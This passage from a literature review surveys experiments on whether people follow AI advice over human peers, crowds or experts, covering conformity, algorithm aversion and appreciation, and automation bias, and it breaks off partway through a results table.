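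People don't always rely more on AI than on their peers, even for numerical tasks. Fu and Hanaki cite experiments by Zheng and colleagues (2025) that found no systematic tendency to do so among people making numerical estimates.

### One AI or six people who agree

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, recreated Asch's original situation more closely than a study can by just labelling advice as a crowd's. They gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same answer aloud. The participant answered fifth, after four of the confederates. Other participants heard a single synthetic voice that they believed was an AI's. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the group or the AI gave an answer that most people would reject.

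The single AI moved people less than the human group did. Venerina and colleagues scored each person's distance from a set of reference answers, with a lower score meaning more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority and 1.56 with the AI, a large difference of 0.83 standard deviations. In a third condition, the AI added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, and the average was 1.23. That was not reliably different from the majority's score, but with about 40 people in each condition, the experiment was too small to show that the two were equally influential. The group of six people gave no reasons, so only the AI without reasons is a like-for-like comparison.

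The researchers' description of their score conflicts with the ranking they report. They say the reference answers came from a control group that received no advice, yet the advice was meant to contradict what that group chose. If the score measured distance from the control group's answers, a lower number would mean less conformity, and the ranking would reverse. However, interviews with participants support the reported ranking. Those who had heard the AI without reasons called it soulless or poorly trained, and one said that a crowd might judge them while an AI could do nothing to them. Participants in the group condition talked about pressure, anxiety and fear of being judged.

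Participants often agreed with the group aloud but wrote a different answer on a private form. In the group condition, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 0.8% when the AI gave no reasons and 2.6% when it did. If the conformity scores come from spoken answers, the majority's lead could shrink or disappear in private. Venerina and colleagues argue that the AI with reasons changed people's minds. The match between spoken and written answers fits that claim, but participants gave both within moments of each other, so it is little evidence of whether a change would last.

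The experiments that recorded people's answers line up as follows:

| Experiment | AI source | Human source | Identical advice? | Which moved people more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogert and colleagues | one algorithm | average of 5,000 people | yes | AI, by 0.06 to 0.11 in weight |
| Liel and Zalmanson | one AI | a crowd, by label only | yes | AI |
| Lee and colleagues | four AI services | four named people | yes | AI, by 0.18 standard deviations |
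| Fu and Hanaki | one ChatGPT estimate | one student | no | AI, by 0.18 to 0.27 in weight |
| Venerina and colleagues | one AI voice, no reasons | six people agreeing aloud | yes | the people, by 0.83 standard deviations |

*Human, AI, or Hybrid?* (Sultan, Kurvers and Hertwig, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 16,000 people in the United States and Europe, that tests whether advice from crowds of humans, crowds of language models or mixtures of the two helps people spot misinformation. The conference abstract contains no results. Because the AI advice also comes from a crowd, the experiment will provide more evidence about whether people prefer human or artificial groups than about how much a single AI influences them.

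People move roughly 6 to 11 percentage points further towards numerical advice when it is attributed to an algorithm than when the same advice is attributed to a crowd. This is about the same as the effect of telling people that an adviser is good, which added 5 to 11 points in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. Three of the five experiments compared one AI with several people. In two of these, participants were only told that the advice came from several people, and the AI had more influence. In the third, by Venerina and colleagues, participants watched the people agree, and the AI had less influence than the group.

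## When one AI and several people disagree, whom do people follow, and whom should they?

The experiments in the last section gave each participant one kind of adviser at a time. But people can ask both a chatbot and their friends, and the answers may conflict. Suppose a chatbot tells the gardener to plant the tulips now, and three neighbours all say to wait until November.

### How many people one AI should outweigh

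Suppose the gardener starts with even odds on which choice is better. If the chatbot is right about such questions 90% of the time, it is nine times as likely to recommend planting now when that is the better choice as when it isn't (0.9 divided by 0.1). For a neighbour who is right 65% of the time, the ratio is 0.65 divided by 0.35, or about 1.86. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the ratios multiply, so three neighbours who agree have a combined ratio of about 6.4. The chatbot's ratio is higher, so the gardener should plant now.

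Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. One adviser with accuracy *p* outweighs *n* people with accuracy *q* who all disagree with it when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} > n \,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The chatbot scores 2.20 and the three neighbours 1.86, so it is better to follow the chatbot. A fourth neighbour who agreed with the others would raise the group's score to 2.48 and make it better to follow the group. Neither choice is very certain, because the chatbot has a 58% chance of being right against three neighbours and a 43% chance against four.

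The gardener's own hunch counts too. If it is right 65% of the time and favours waiting, it adds as much as a fourth neighbour's opinion. Opposing opinions from equally accurate people cancel out, so a vote of seven to three is worth the same as four to none.

This table gives the largest unanimous group that one AI outweighs:

| AI's accuracy | People right 55% of the time | People right 65% of the time | People right 80% of the time |
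|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 2 | none (it ties with one) |
| 90% | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 99% | 22 | 7 | 3 |

An AI that is right 90% of the time outweighs ten people who are barely better than a coin toss, but not two people who are each right 80% of the time. Accuracy has to be judged on the question at hand. A chatbot that answers gardening questions well in general may do much worse on questions about a particular street, where the neighbours have seen which beds flood.

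A similar rule applies to numerical estimates. If advisers' errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, an adviser whose errors are typically half as large as the others' should get as much weight as four of the others combined.

### When three people count as one

Suppose the three neighbours are all repeating the same newspaper column. Their agreement is then no extra evidence, so together they score 0.62, the same as one person, and the chatbot's chance of being right rises from 58% to 83%.

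Condorcet's jury theorem also depends on independence. If the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each is more likely to be wrong, larger groups do worse. This is because, in the formula above, a person who is right more than half the time has a positive score and a person who is right less than half the time has a negative one.

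People who consult the same chatbot no longer vote independently, because they all repeat its mistakes. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If 30 of them instead copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, those 30 become much more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 90%, almost exactly the same as the chatbot's. Whenever the chatbot is wrong, all 30 vote wrong, and the other 71 people outvote them only about 3% of the time.

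Copying can also help. In a group of 11 such people, the majority is right only 75% of the time, but this would rise to about 89% if three of them copied the chatbot. A small group of weak judges gains more from the chatbot's accuracy than it loses in independence, while a large independent crowd has little to gain.

An AI can turn a correct majority into an incorrect one. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), lay people judged health-related statements before and after reading feedback from an AI. For five statements, the researchers made some of the feedback false. The majority was initially right about three of the five, but plausible false feedback made it wrong about all three. Much of the agreement in a later poll of these participants would have been the AI's opinion counted many times.

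People can also pass an AI's verdict on to each other. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, studied how people judge news when they have opinions from an AI, an expert and other lay people. Part of the AI's influence came through the other lay people's opinions. Participants gave those opinions less weight when they matched the AI's, which makes sense if the other lay people might have been following the AI. In exploratory analyses, the AI had more influence than the expert.

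### What people do when advisers clash

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) used the same arithmetic to measure how people handle conflicting advice. Sixty American online workers played assistant physicians and decided whether imaginary patients had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, another bowel disease. Each patient had a symptom that pointed to the right disease two-thirds of the time. The medical record also contained one to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians, each supposedly working from independent information and right two-thirds of the time. Participants chose a disease, stated how sure they were, and earned small bonuses for correct choices and well-calibrated confidence.

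Every piece of evidence was equally strong, so an ideal participant would have counted the pieces on each side. Zhong and colleagues estimated how far each piece moved participants' confidence, on a scale where 1 means as far as the evidence justified. The weight was 1.41 for the participant's own evidence (the symptom), 1.00 for each human clinician and 0.87 for each AI clinician. Participants therefore treated a symptom that was right 67% of the time as if it were right about 73% of the time, and an equally accurate AI clinician as if it were right about 65% of the time. The difference between the weights for human and AI clinicians was statistically reliable, but it amounts to only about two percentage points of accuracy.

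In some rounds, the symptom and one AI pointed to one disease while two humans chose the other. The evidence was evenly balanced, and participants went with the symptom and the AI 57% of the time. When the symptom and one human pointed to one disease and two AIs chose the other, participants went with the symptom and the human 69% of the time. This preference for people disappeared when the evidence was strongest. When two clinicians agreed with the symptom and nobody dissented, participants followed the symptom 89% of the time, whether the clinicians were human or AI.

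Zhong and colleagues' participants slightly preferred people, while Bogert and colleagues' participants preferred an algorithm. The difference may be due to what participants knew about accuracy. Bogert and colleagues let participants guess how good each source was, whereas Zhong and colleagues told them that all the advisers were equally accurate, which removed the most obvious reason to favour the AI.

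A follow-up experiment with 50 people set three human advisers against one AI, or three AIs against one human. Bar charts showed the advisers' accuracy, which varied from round to round. When each member of the majority was more accurate than the lone adviser, participants sided with the majority 75% of the time, whether it was human or AI. When the lone adviser was more accurate, they sided with a human majority 32% of the time and an AI majority 31% of the time. They therefore followed a lone AI over three less accurate humans about 68% of the time, and a lone human over three less accurate AIs about as often. Participants gave both human and AI advice a weight of 0.30.

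Zhong and colleagues conclude that people combine the number of advisers with their accuracy instead of following the majority. The percentages show that participants paid attention to accuracy, but not that they combined it with number correctly. In one of the researchers' examples, three advisers are each right 55% of the time and a lone adviser is right 70% of the time. People should follow the lone adviser, who scores 0.85 to the group's 0.60. But if the three were each right 60% of the time, they would score 1.22 together, and people should follow them even though each is less accurate than the lone adviser. Someone who always followed the most accurate adviser would get that case wrong.

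Participants also made poor use of strong evidence. They chose the likelier diagnosis 68% of the time whether its probability was 56% or 99%. With a weight of 0.30, an adviser who is right 90% of the time has about as much influence as one who is right 66% of the time should have. Zhong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that keeping track of changing accuracy overloaded people.

Both experiments had so few participants that they could easily have missed modest differences between humans and AIs. The advisers were only entries in an imaginary medical record, with no voices or arguments, and the participants were lay people pretending to be doctors.

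The data are probably several years old, too. The paper gives no collection dates, but the ethics approval for the first experiment has a number beginning with 21. Zhong and colleagues also describe that experiment's pay of £9.90 an hour as above the national minimum wage, which was true in Britain only until April 2023. Many participants may therefore not have used a chatbot before they answered.

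Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested a simpler conflict, between one AI and one person, using real opinions from both. In their first experiment, 428 online workers decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some workers also saw the judgment of one person who had read the same review earlier. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant judging a typical review had an 87% chance of agreeing with a correct AI when no second opinion was available. The chance fell to between 67% and 73% when the other person disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, the same kind of disagreement was associated with a drop from 79% to between 49% and 59%.

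In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, a single dissenting person weakened the AI's influence whether the AI was right or wrong, and overall accuracy didn't reliably change. When the other person agreed with the AI, people didn't follow it more. In another experiment, with 516 workers, the second opinions were attributed either to another worker or to a different AI, and the label made no detectable difference. Lu and colleagues didn't record participants' own first answers, so some of those who agreed with the AI would have given the same answer without it. Asch likewise found that one dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence, even when the dissenter was wrong.

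A crowd can outweigh both human and AI experts on a question of taste. Penn State's *AI advice as influential as humans', but positive crowd opinion still overpowers* describes an experiment in which 353 people viewed a screenshot of a website that recommends photos for business profiles. The site showed feedback from a human or AI expert and other users' opinions. Human and AI experts were equally influential, but both lost influence when they disliked a photo that other users liked.

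*When expert recommendation contradicts peer opinion* doesn't show that people always follow a crowd over an AI. They followed the crowd when it liked a profile photo and the AI didn't, and they may have preferred to believe that the photo was fine. Following the crowd was also reasonable here, because a profile photo is supposed to appeal to other people, so their liking it is close to being the right answer. On a factual question, such as when to plant tulips, an answer's popularity doesn't make it right.

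No participant in these experiments faced a live group that openly contradicted an AI. A 2024 review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, concluded that agreement and disagreement among AI and human advisers needed more study. In February 2026, researchers registered *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice*, an image recognition trial that varies the source of advice and the number of advisers. It should show whether one AI influences people more than several humans do, but each participant receives only one kind of advice, so none sees the two disagree.

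### Is it harder to contradict people?

Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight participants gave human advice in their first experiment to normative influence. But Liel and Zalmanson found that workers felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI, and they argue that algorithms also exert normative pressure.

The two teams measured different things. Zhong and colleagues count any extra weight on one of two equally accurate advisers as normative influence. But their participants had no audience and no adviser to disappoint. The researchers acknowledge that participants who simply doubted that the AI was right two-thirds of the time would have produced the same result. Liel and Zalmanson asked about discomfort directly, but discomfort can come from self-doubt as well as social pressure.

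Experiments with a real audience provide better evidence. Venerina and colleagues found that people often agreed with a group aloud while privately writing something else, but almost never did so with an AI. This fits earlier research on robots. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* reports that work separating normative from informational influence found that humans had more normative influence, while informational influence was similar for humans, computers and robots.

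The photo experiment also suggests that group membership matters more for human advisers than for AI ones. Participants tended to give more weight to a human expert's criticism when the expert's national background was similar to their own than when the expert's country was unknown. Giving the AI a nationality made no apparent difference.

An AI may still exert social pressure if someone gives it power over people. In an experiment in Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (2024), giving an authority figure the power to punish participants led them to make worse decisions, and AI authorities had about as much influence as human ones. The discomfort of Liel and Zalmanson's workers may likewise have come partly from the employer behind the AI, who controlled their pay. The gardener can ignore a chatbot at home without penalty, but still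 has to deal with the neighbours.

### Who is more often right?

To use the log-odds rule, people need to know how accurate each side is, and in ordinary life they usually aren't told. Researchers have compared the accuracy of AI and human groups on several kinds of question, and the results depend a good deal on which AI and which people they chose.

*Misinformation Detection by AI Chatbots and Humans* tested 15 major chatbots and 2,461 people on claims about politics and vaccines. The chatbots told true claims from false ones much more accurately than the people did. They were also more accurate than the pooled judgment of many people, known as the "wisdom of crowds", which in earlier research came close to the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

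But many of the chatbots were also biased, about as much as the human participants. Some tended to accept or reject claims regardless of whether they were true, and some favoured claims with a particular slant. The chatbots also varied widely in accuracy, so no single value of *p* in the formula fits every AI. If a million people consult the same chatbot, its bias becomes a shared error, and their biases no longer cancel out.

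Personal advice often can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers ask people to judge its quality. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and collected four replies to each: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and responses from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without knowing which was which, 161 people with jobs such as teacher, counsellor or fitness coach ranked both models' replies above both human comments. The gap widened when they considered the long-term benefit to the person asking.

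Both models are now old, but newer ones don't necessarily give better advice. Raters scored GPT-5 slightly below GPT-4o on almost every measure, even though GPT-5 does better on general benchmarks. The raters judged only how good the advice looked, because nobody followed it to see whether it worked. A top-voted comment is one person's advice that many others liked, perhaps because it was funny or arrived early, so it is not quite a human consensus.

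Forecasting is a stricter test because predictions can be checked against what happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

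A larger team of all 274 bots did worse, trailing the professionals by about 12 points. The jury theorem doesn't imply that a larger group will do better when the added members are less accurate or make the same mistakes as everyone else. A gardener who adds ten more chatbots to the discussion may have the same problem.

Wilson compares two teams, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes closer to comparing one AI with a human consensus. The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with that median. The leading system ranked above the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of future events.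 That system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models, so it is not strictly a single AI.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment, a company whose clients use superforecasters' predictions, disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI tied to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to news. It also cites the large leads Metaculus has reported for its professionals, but by Wilson's figures those leads had almost vanished in 2026.

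*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench from August 2026, found that 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A market price is already a consensus of many people, so an AI that starts from the price is not an independent adviser. If the market puts an event at 70% and the AI says 72%, the AI's forecast adds little to the market price. If the AI says 90% instead, its record on these questions gives no clear reason to prefer its forecast to the crowd's.

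## On which tasks, and for whom, does the preference reverse?

A gardener who sees a chatbot give bad planting advice three times may go back to asking the neighbours, even if they gave bad advice five times. Some researchers have found this algorithm aversion, while others have found algorithm appreciation, a preference for the algorithm's advice, on similar tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whom they compared the algorithm with and whether participants had already seen it make mistakes.

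### Before and after seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could bet on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and used application details to predict how real business students had ranked in their class. Some first made 15 practice predictions and saw their results. Others saw the model's results, both sets, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

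People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it missed a student's true position by about 23 percentile points on average, compared with about 27 for participants. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but not to prefer a less accurate forecaster.

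Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, even in two experiments where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The task in both was to estimate how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and the human results saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts, and the difference was reliable in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

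Pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain why people are less likely to choose a model after seeing its results. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier, and those who had seen the model's results were again less likely to choose it.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the 2015 paper who had seen no results chose the model more often than they chose themselves or the stranger. The best-known evidence for algorithm aversion therefore also contains evidence that people start out favouring algorithms, which many people who cite the paper overlook.

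In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice under different labels, without showing how accurate earlier advice had been:

| Task | Participants | Human label | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
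| Predict whom someone would find attractive | 286 | 48 other people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 102 | one other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The first three rows compare one algorithm with a human consensus, and the algorithm's lead of 0.12 to 0.16 is a little larger than the one Bogert and colleagues found later. The first row is especially odd because people gave the same crowd's average about 50% more weight when the label mentioned an algorithm. The label said that an algorithm had run calculations on earlier participants' estimates, but the calculation was simply an average.

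Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a professional mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. They were wrong about both the size and the direction of the difference, since participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice.

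### An algorithm compared with whom?

Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task and asked them to choose, before making any estimate, whose answer would determine their bonus. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own answer than when it was another participant's. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be attachment to one's own opinion.

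Whether the human advice comes from one stranger or a crowd seems to matter less. In both experiments where people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, the algorithm led by 0.15, although the human advice was attributed to many people in one and a single person in the other. The two experiments drew participants from different places, so the identical leads may be partly coincidence, but Mannes also found that people rely on large groups only a little more than on small ones. An algorithm can have more influence than a human consensus partly because people give the consensus so little credit.

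People are much more likely to prefer a human to AI when the human is a qualified professional. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found a modest overall preference for humans, of 0.21 standard deviations. Their full results, posted online as *Descriptive Statistics*, show that the preference was 0.27 when the human was an expert and almost exactly zero when the human wasn't. About 81% of the results involved an expert. Studies that compare AI with doctors, recruiters and financial advisers will therefore show more aversion to AI than studies that compare it with anonymous crowds, even if the same people take part in both.

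Experiments with chatbots fit this pattern fairly well. For *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects in April 2023. All the advice came from a GPT-3.5 model, but half of the students were told it came from an "expert" and the other half that it came from an "AI chatbot". The label had no reliable effect on how much weight students gave the advice. For answers without a written justification, the estimated weight was about 0.03 higher with the chatbot label, plus or minus roughly 0.12.

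That margin includes every effect that Bogert and colleagues found, so Zhang's result doesn't show that labels are irrelevant. Zhang calculates that confirming an effect as small as the estimate would take a sample about four times as large. It also matters that the alternative adviser was an expert, even a vaguely described one. Students in Fu and Hanaki's 2025 study likewise gave similar weight to ChatGPT and academic linguists.

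People can prefer a human adviser to an AI when the human has a clear professional qualification. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On questions about cholesterol and chest pain, the nurse's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse, which scored no higher than ChatGPT despite its medical training.

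The nurse's lead was 8 to 10% of the scale when participants rated credibility, but only about 5% when they rated whether the patient should take the advice. Participants were judging advice to someone else and had no symptom or decision of their own. A patient with chest pain at midnight who can reach a chatbot but not a nurse might behave differently.

### Which tasks and which people?

Castelo and colleagues (2019), in *Task-dependent algorithm aversion*, argued that people trust algorithms less on subjective tasks, which seem to call for intuition or taste, than on objective ones with measurable answers. Later evidence for this is weak. Zehnle and colleagues found a preference for humans of 0.26 standard deviations on subjective tasks and 0.19 on objective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues preferred the algorithm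 even for predicting attraction. But they were predicting someone else's taste, which has a right answer. They might not have let an algorithm choose their own date. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes a similar suggestion that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves.

People's beliefs about an AI's ability explain the reversal better than whether the task is objective. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants identical advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or people, on four tasks with right answers. Under the AI label, participants changed their answers about 6 percentage points more often when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes from census data, but about 6 points less often when spotting sarcasm in online posts. They expected an AI to be better at the first three tasks and people to be better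 at spotting sarcasm. These beliefs mattered even though the researchers had told everyone that their adviser was 80% accurate.

Beliefs about accuracy can be mistaken. The students in Zhang's study overestimated the chatbot's accuracy in elementary mathematics and underestimated it in ten other subjects. When they gave the chatbot's or the expert's answer less than a 10% chance of being right, it was right 42% of the time.

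Seeing mistakes doesn't always turn people against an algorithm. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still agreed more with a computer system's arguments on logic problems after seeing it make errors. Zhang's students learned the right answer after every question, and they lost confidence in an inaccurate chatbot only slightly faster than in an inaccurate expert, a difference that could be chance. The kind of mistake may also matter. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people lost more trust in a chatbot after an unhelpful answer unlike one a person would give than after an equally unhelpful but more humanlike one.

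People also tolerate errors better if they have some control over the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. This matters for chatbots because users can nearly always take part of an answer and change the rest. Similarly, in the pooled results of Zehnle and colleagues, people clearly preferred humans when the AI had extensive autonomy (0.28 standard deviations) but showed almost no preference when its autonomy was limited (0.05).

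Difficulty seems to increase deference to any adviser more than it changes which adviser people prefer, as in the experiments by Bogert and colleagues. Zhang's students gave roughly 6 points more weight to advice on subjects that made them uncomfortable, and the increase was not reliably larger for the chatbot than for the expert. Dietvorst and colleagues made success easier for some participants by paying for any prediction within 20 percentile points instead of 5. Those participants were more confident in their own forecasts and no less confident in the model's, but fewer of them chose the model.

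Expertise makes people harder to influence. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 70 national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work gave algorithmic advice less weight than 301 lay people did, which made them less accurate. They didn't necessarily prefer human advice, since experts may discount advice from any source. Vodrahalli and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions. The dermatologists changed their answers on 29.7% of cases after AI advice and 29.8% after human advice, and those with more years of practice changed them less often. The advice was right 83% of the time and the dermatologists' first answers 68%, so they would have done better by taking the advice more often. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for either source.

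Distrust of experts may affect the preference as much as expertise does. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed, for example, that home remedies are often better than a doctor's prescriptions. The more people agreed with such statements, the more competent they thought the AI nurse, although the correlation was small (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Those who agreed more also thought the human nurse less benevolent. People who already distrust doctors may find an AI a more acceptable authority.

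There is little evidence that higher stakes shift people's preference toward humans. In the pooled results of Zehnle and colleagues, the preference for humans was 0.28 standard deviations for high-stakes tasks and 0.17 for low-stakes ones, but the difference was not reliable. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, the nurse's lead was about the same for chest pain as for cholesterol. Higher stakes did make people warier of surprising advice, whoever gave it. Accurate but counterintuitive advice lost 0.20 points of credibility on the cholesterol question and 0.48 on the chest pain question.

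The last candidate is the wish to be treated as an individual. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and they don't need it to consider their particular circumstances. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a typical case where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as cases where they favour humans. The gardener might trust a chatbot on how far apart to plant tulips but ask a friend which flowers would suit a memorial bed.

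Qin and colleagues tested the idea on 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. Coders rated the 93 situations in those studies for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment seemed necessary. The paper's supplement gives these average preferences, in standard deviations, after removing eight outliers. Positive numbers favour AI:

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
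|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The preference reversed when either condition was unmet, and failing to meet both had no greater effect than failing to meet one. Coders' ratings of how analytical or emotional the situations were did not predict where people would favour AI, which is further evidence that the objective–subjective distinction is too crude.

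These averages are a poor guide to any single experiment. Even where both conditions held, Qin and colleagues estimated that 80% of similar studies would find a preference between −0.14 and +0.67, so some would find mild aversion. Coders rated the situations, and the participants may have seen them differently. The studies also measured many things besides deference, such as whether applicants thought an automated job interview was fair and how comfortable passengers felt in a self-driving car. The articles date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about chatbots that can ask about someone's circumstances and respond to them.

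### Does using chatbots change the preference?

People seem to have become less averse to AI, though the evidence is indirect. In the results Zehnle and colleagues pooled, the average preference for humans fell from 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, people's beliefs about AI showed no preference for humans, but their feelings and behaviour still did (0.17 and 0.19). The fall may also reflect researchers choosing different tasks in different years, and the newest studies date from 2023.

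Zhang looked at individual students instead. Among those who thought they were getting a chatbot's advice, each step up in experience, such as from having heard of chatbots to having used one, was associated with about 5 points more weight on the advice. Among those who thought the adviser was an expert, experience made no reliable difference. This is consistent with students learning from use that chatbots are better than they had assumed. But Zhang had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and the plausible range for the effect runs from zero to 10 points. Students who already trusted chatbots may also have been the first to try them.

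Two years later, Landrum and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI tools rated every adviser as more competent, including the human nurse. Experience did not reliably narrow the gap between the nurse and the AIs. If heavy users are more trusting in general, Zhang's result may be less specific to chatbots than it seems. None of these studies followed the same people as they got used to chatbots, which would be the best way to separate the effect of experience from the traits of people who seek it.

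*In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people split about evenly when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of situations. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others kept their original choice.

Expertise in a subject and familiarity with AI may have opposite effects on deference. Software developers include some of the most practised users of AI, and *From Teacher to Colleague* (2025) found that less experienced ones mainly saw it as a teacher. Experienced developers were more likely to see it as a junior colleague or a content generator, or to give it no role. A beginner who treats the AI as a teacher has more reason to accept its answer and is less able to notice when it is wrong.

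## How often do people follow an AI that is wrong?

The harm from an AI's wrong answers depends on how often people accept them and on how often those people would have been right without the AI. Many studies measure only how often people accept the wrong answers.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Concern about automation bias began in aviation. Autopilots did not end crashes, partly because people became complacent, according to *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine. Researchers such as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran experiments in simulated cockpits in 1999, distinguished two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow an automated aid's mistake, and errors of omission when they miss something because the aid gave no warning.

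Many of the later examples come from medicine. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

Dratsch and colleagues reported much higher rates in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls their experiment the clearest of its kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

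| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps of 37 to 60 points are differences in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions, so they include any help that the right suggestions gave. Radiologists reading the same images without suggestions would probably have scored in between.

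Errors of omission are harder to catch, because nothing on the screen is false. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In their second experiment, they secretly deleted three important steps from ChatGPT's advice for each event, then randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without that advice. People who saw the advice included 17.9% of the deleted steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people who planned alone.

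Plans written with the advice were still better overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% without it. People seem to have treated the AI's list as a nearly finished plan, which gave them many steps they would have missed but made them less likely to look for others.

### A chatbot that gives the tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how people handle a chatbot's mistakes. Its three experiments and a small extra online sample involved 1,372 people. Each person answered seven short puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a pot and a tulip bulb cost £1.10 together, and the pot costs £1 more than the bulb. Many people immediately say the bulb costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

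Most participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window as much as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
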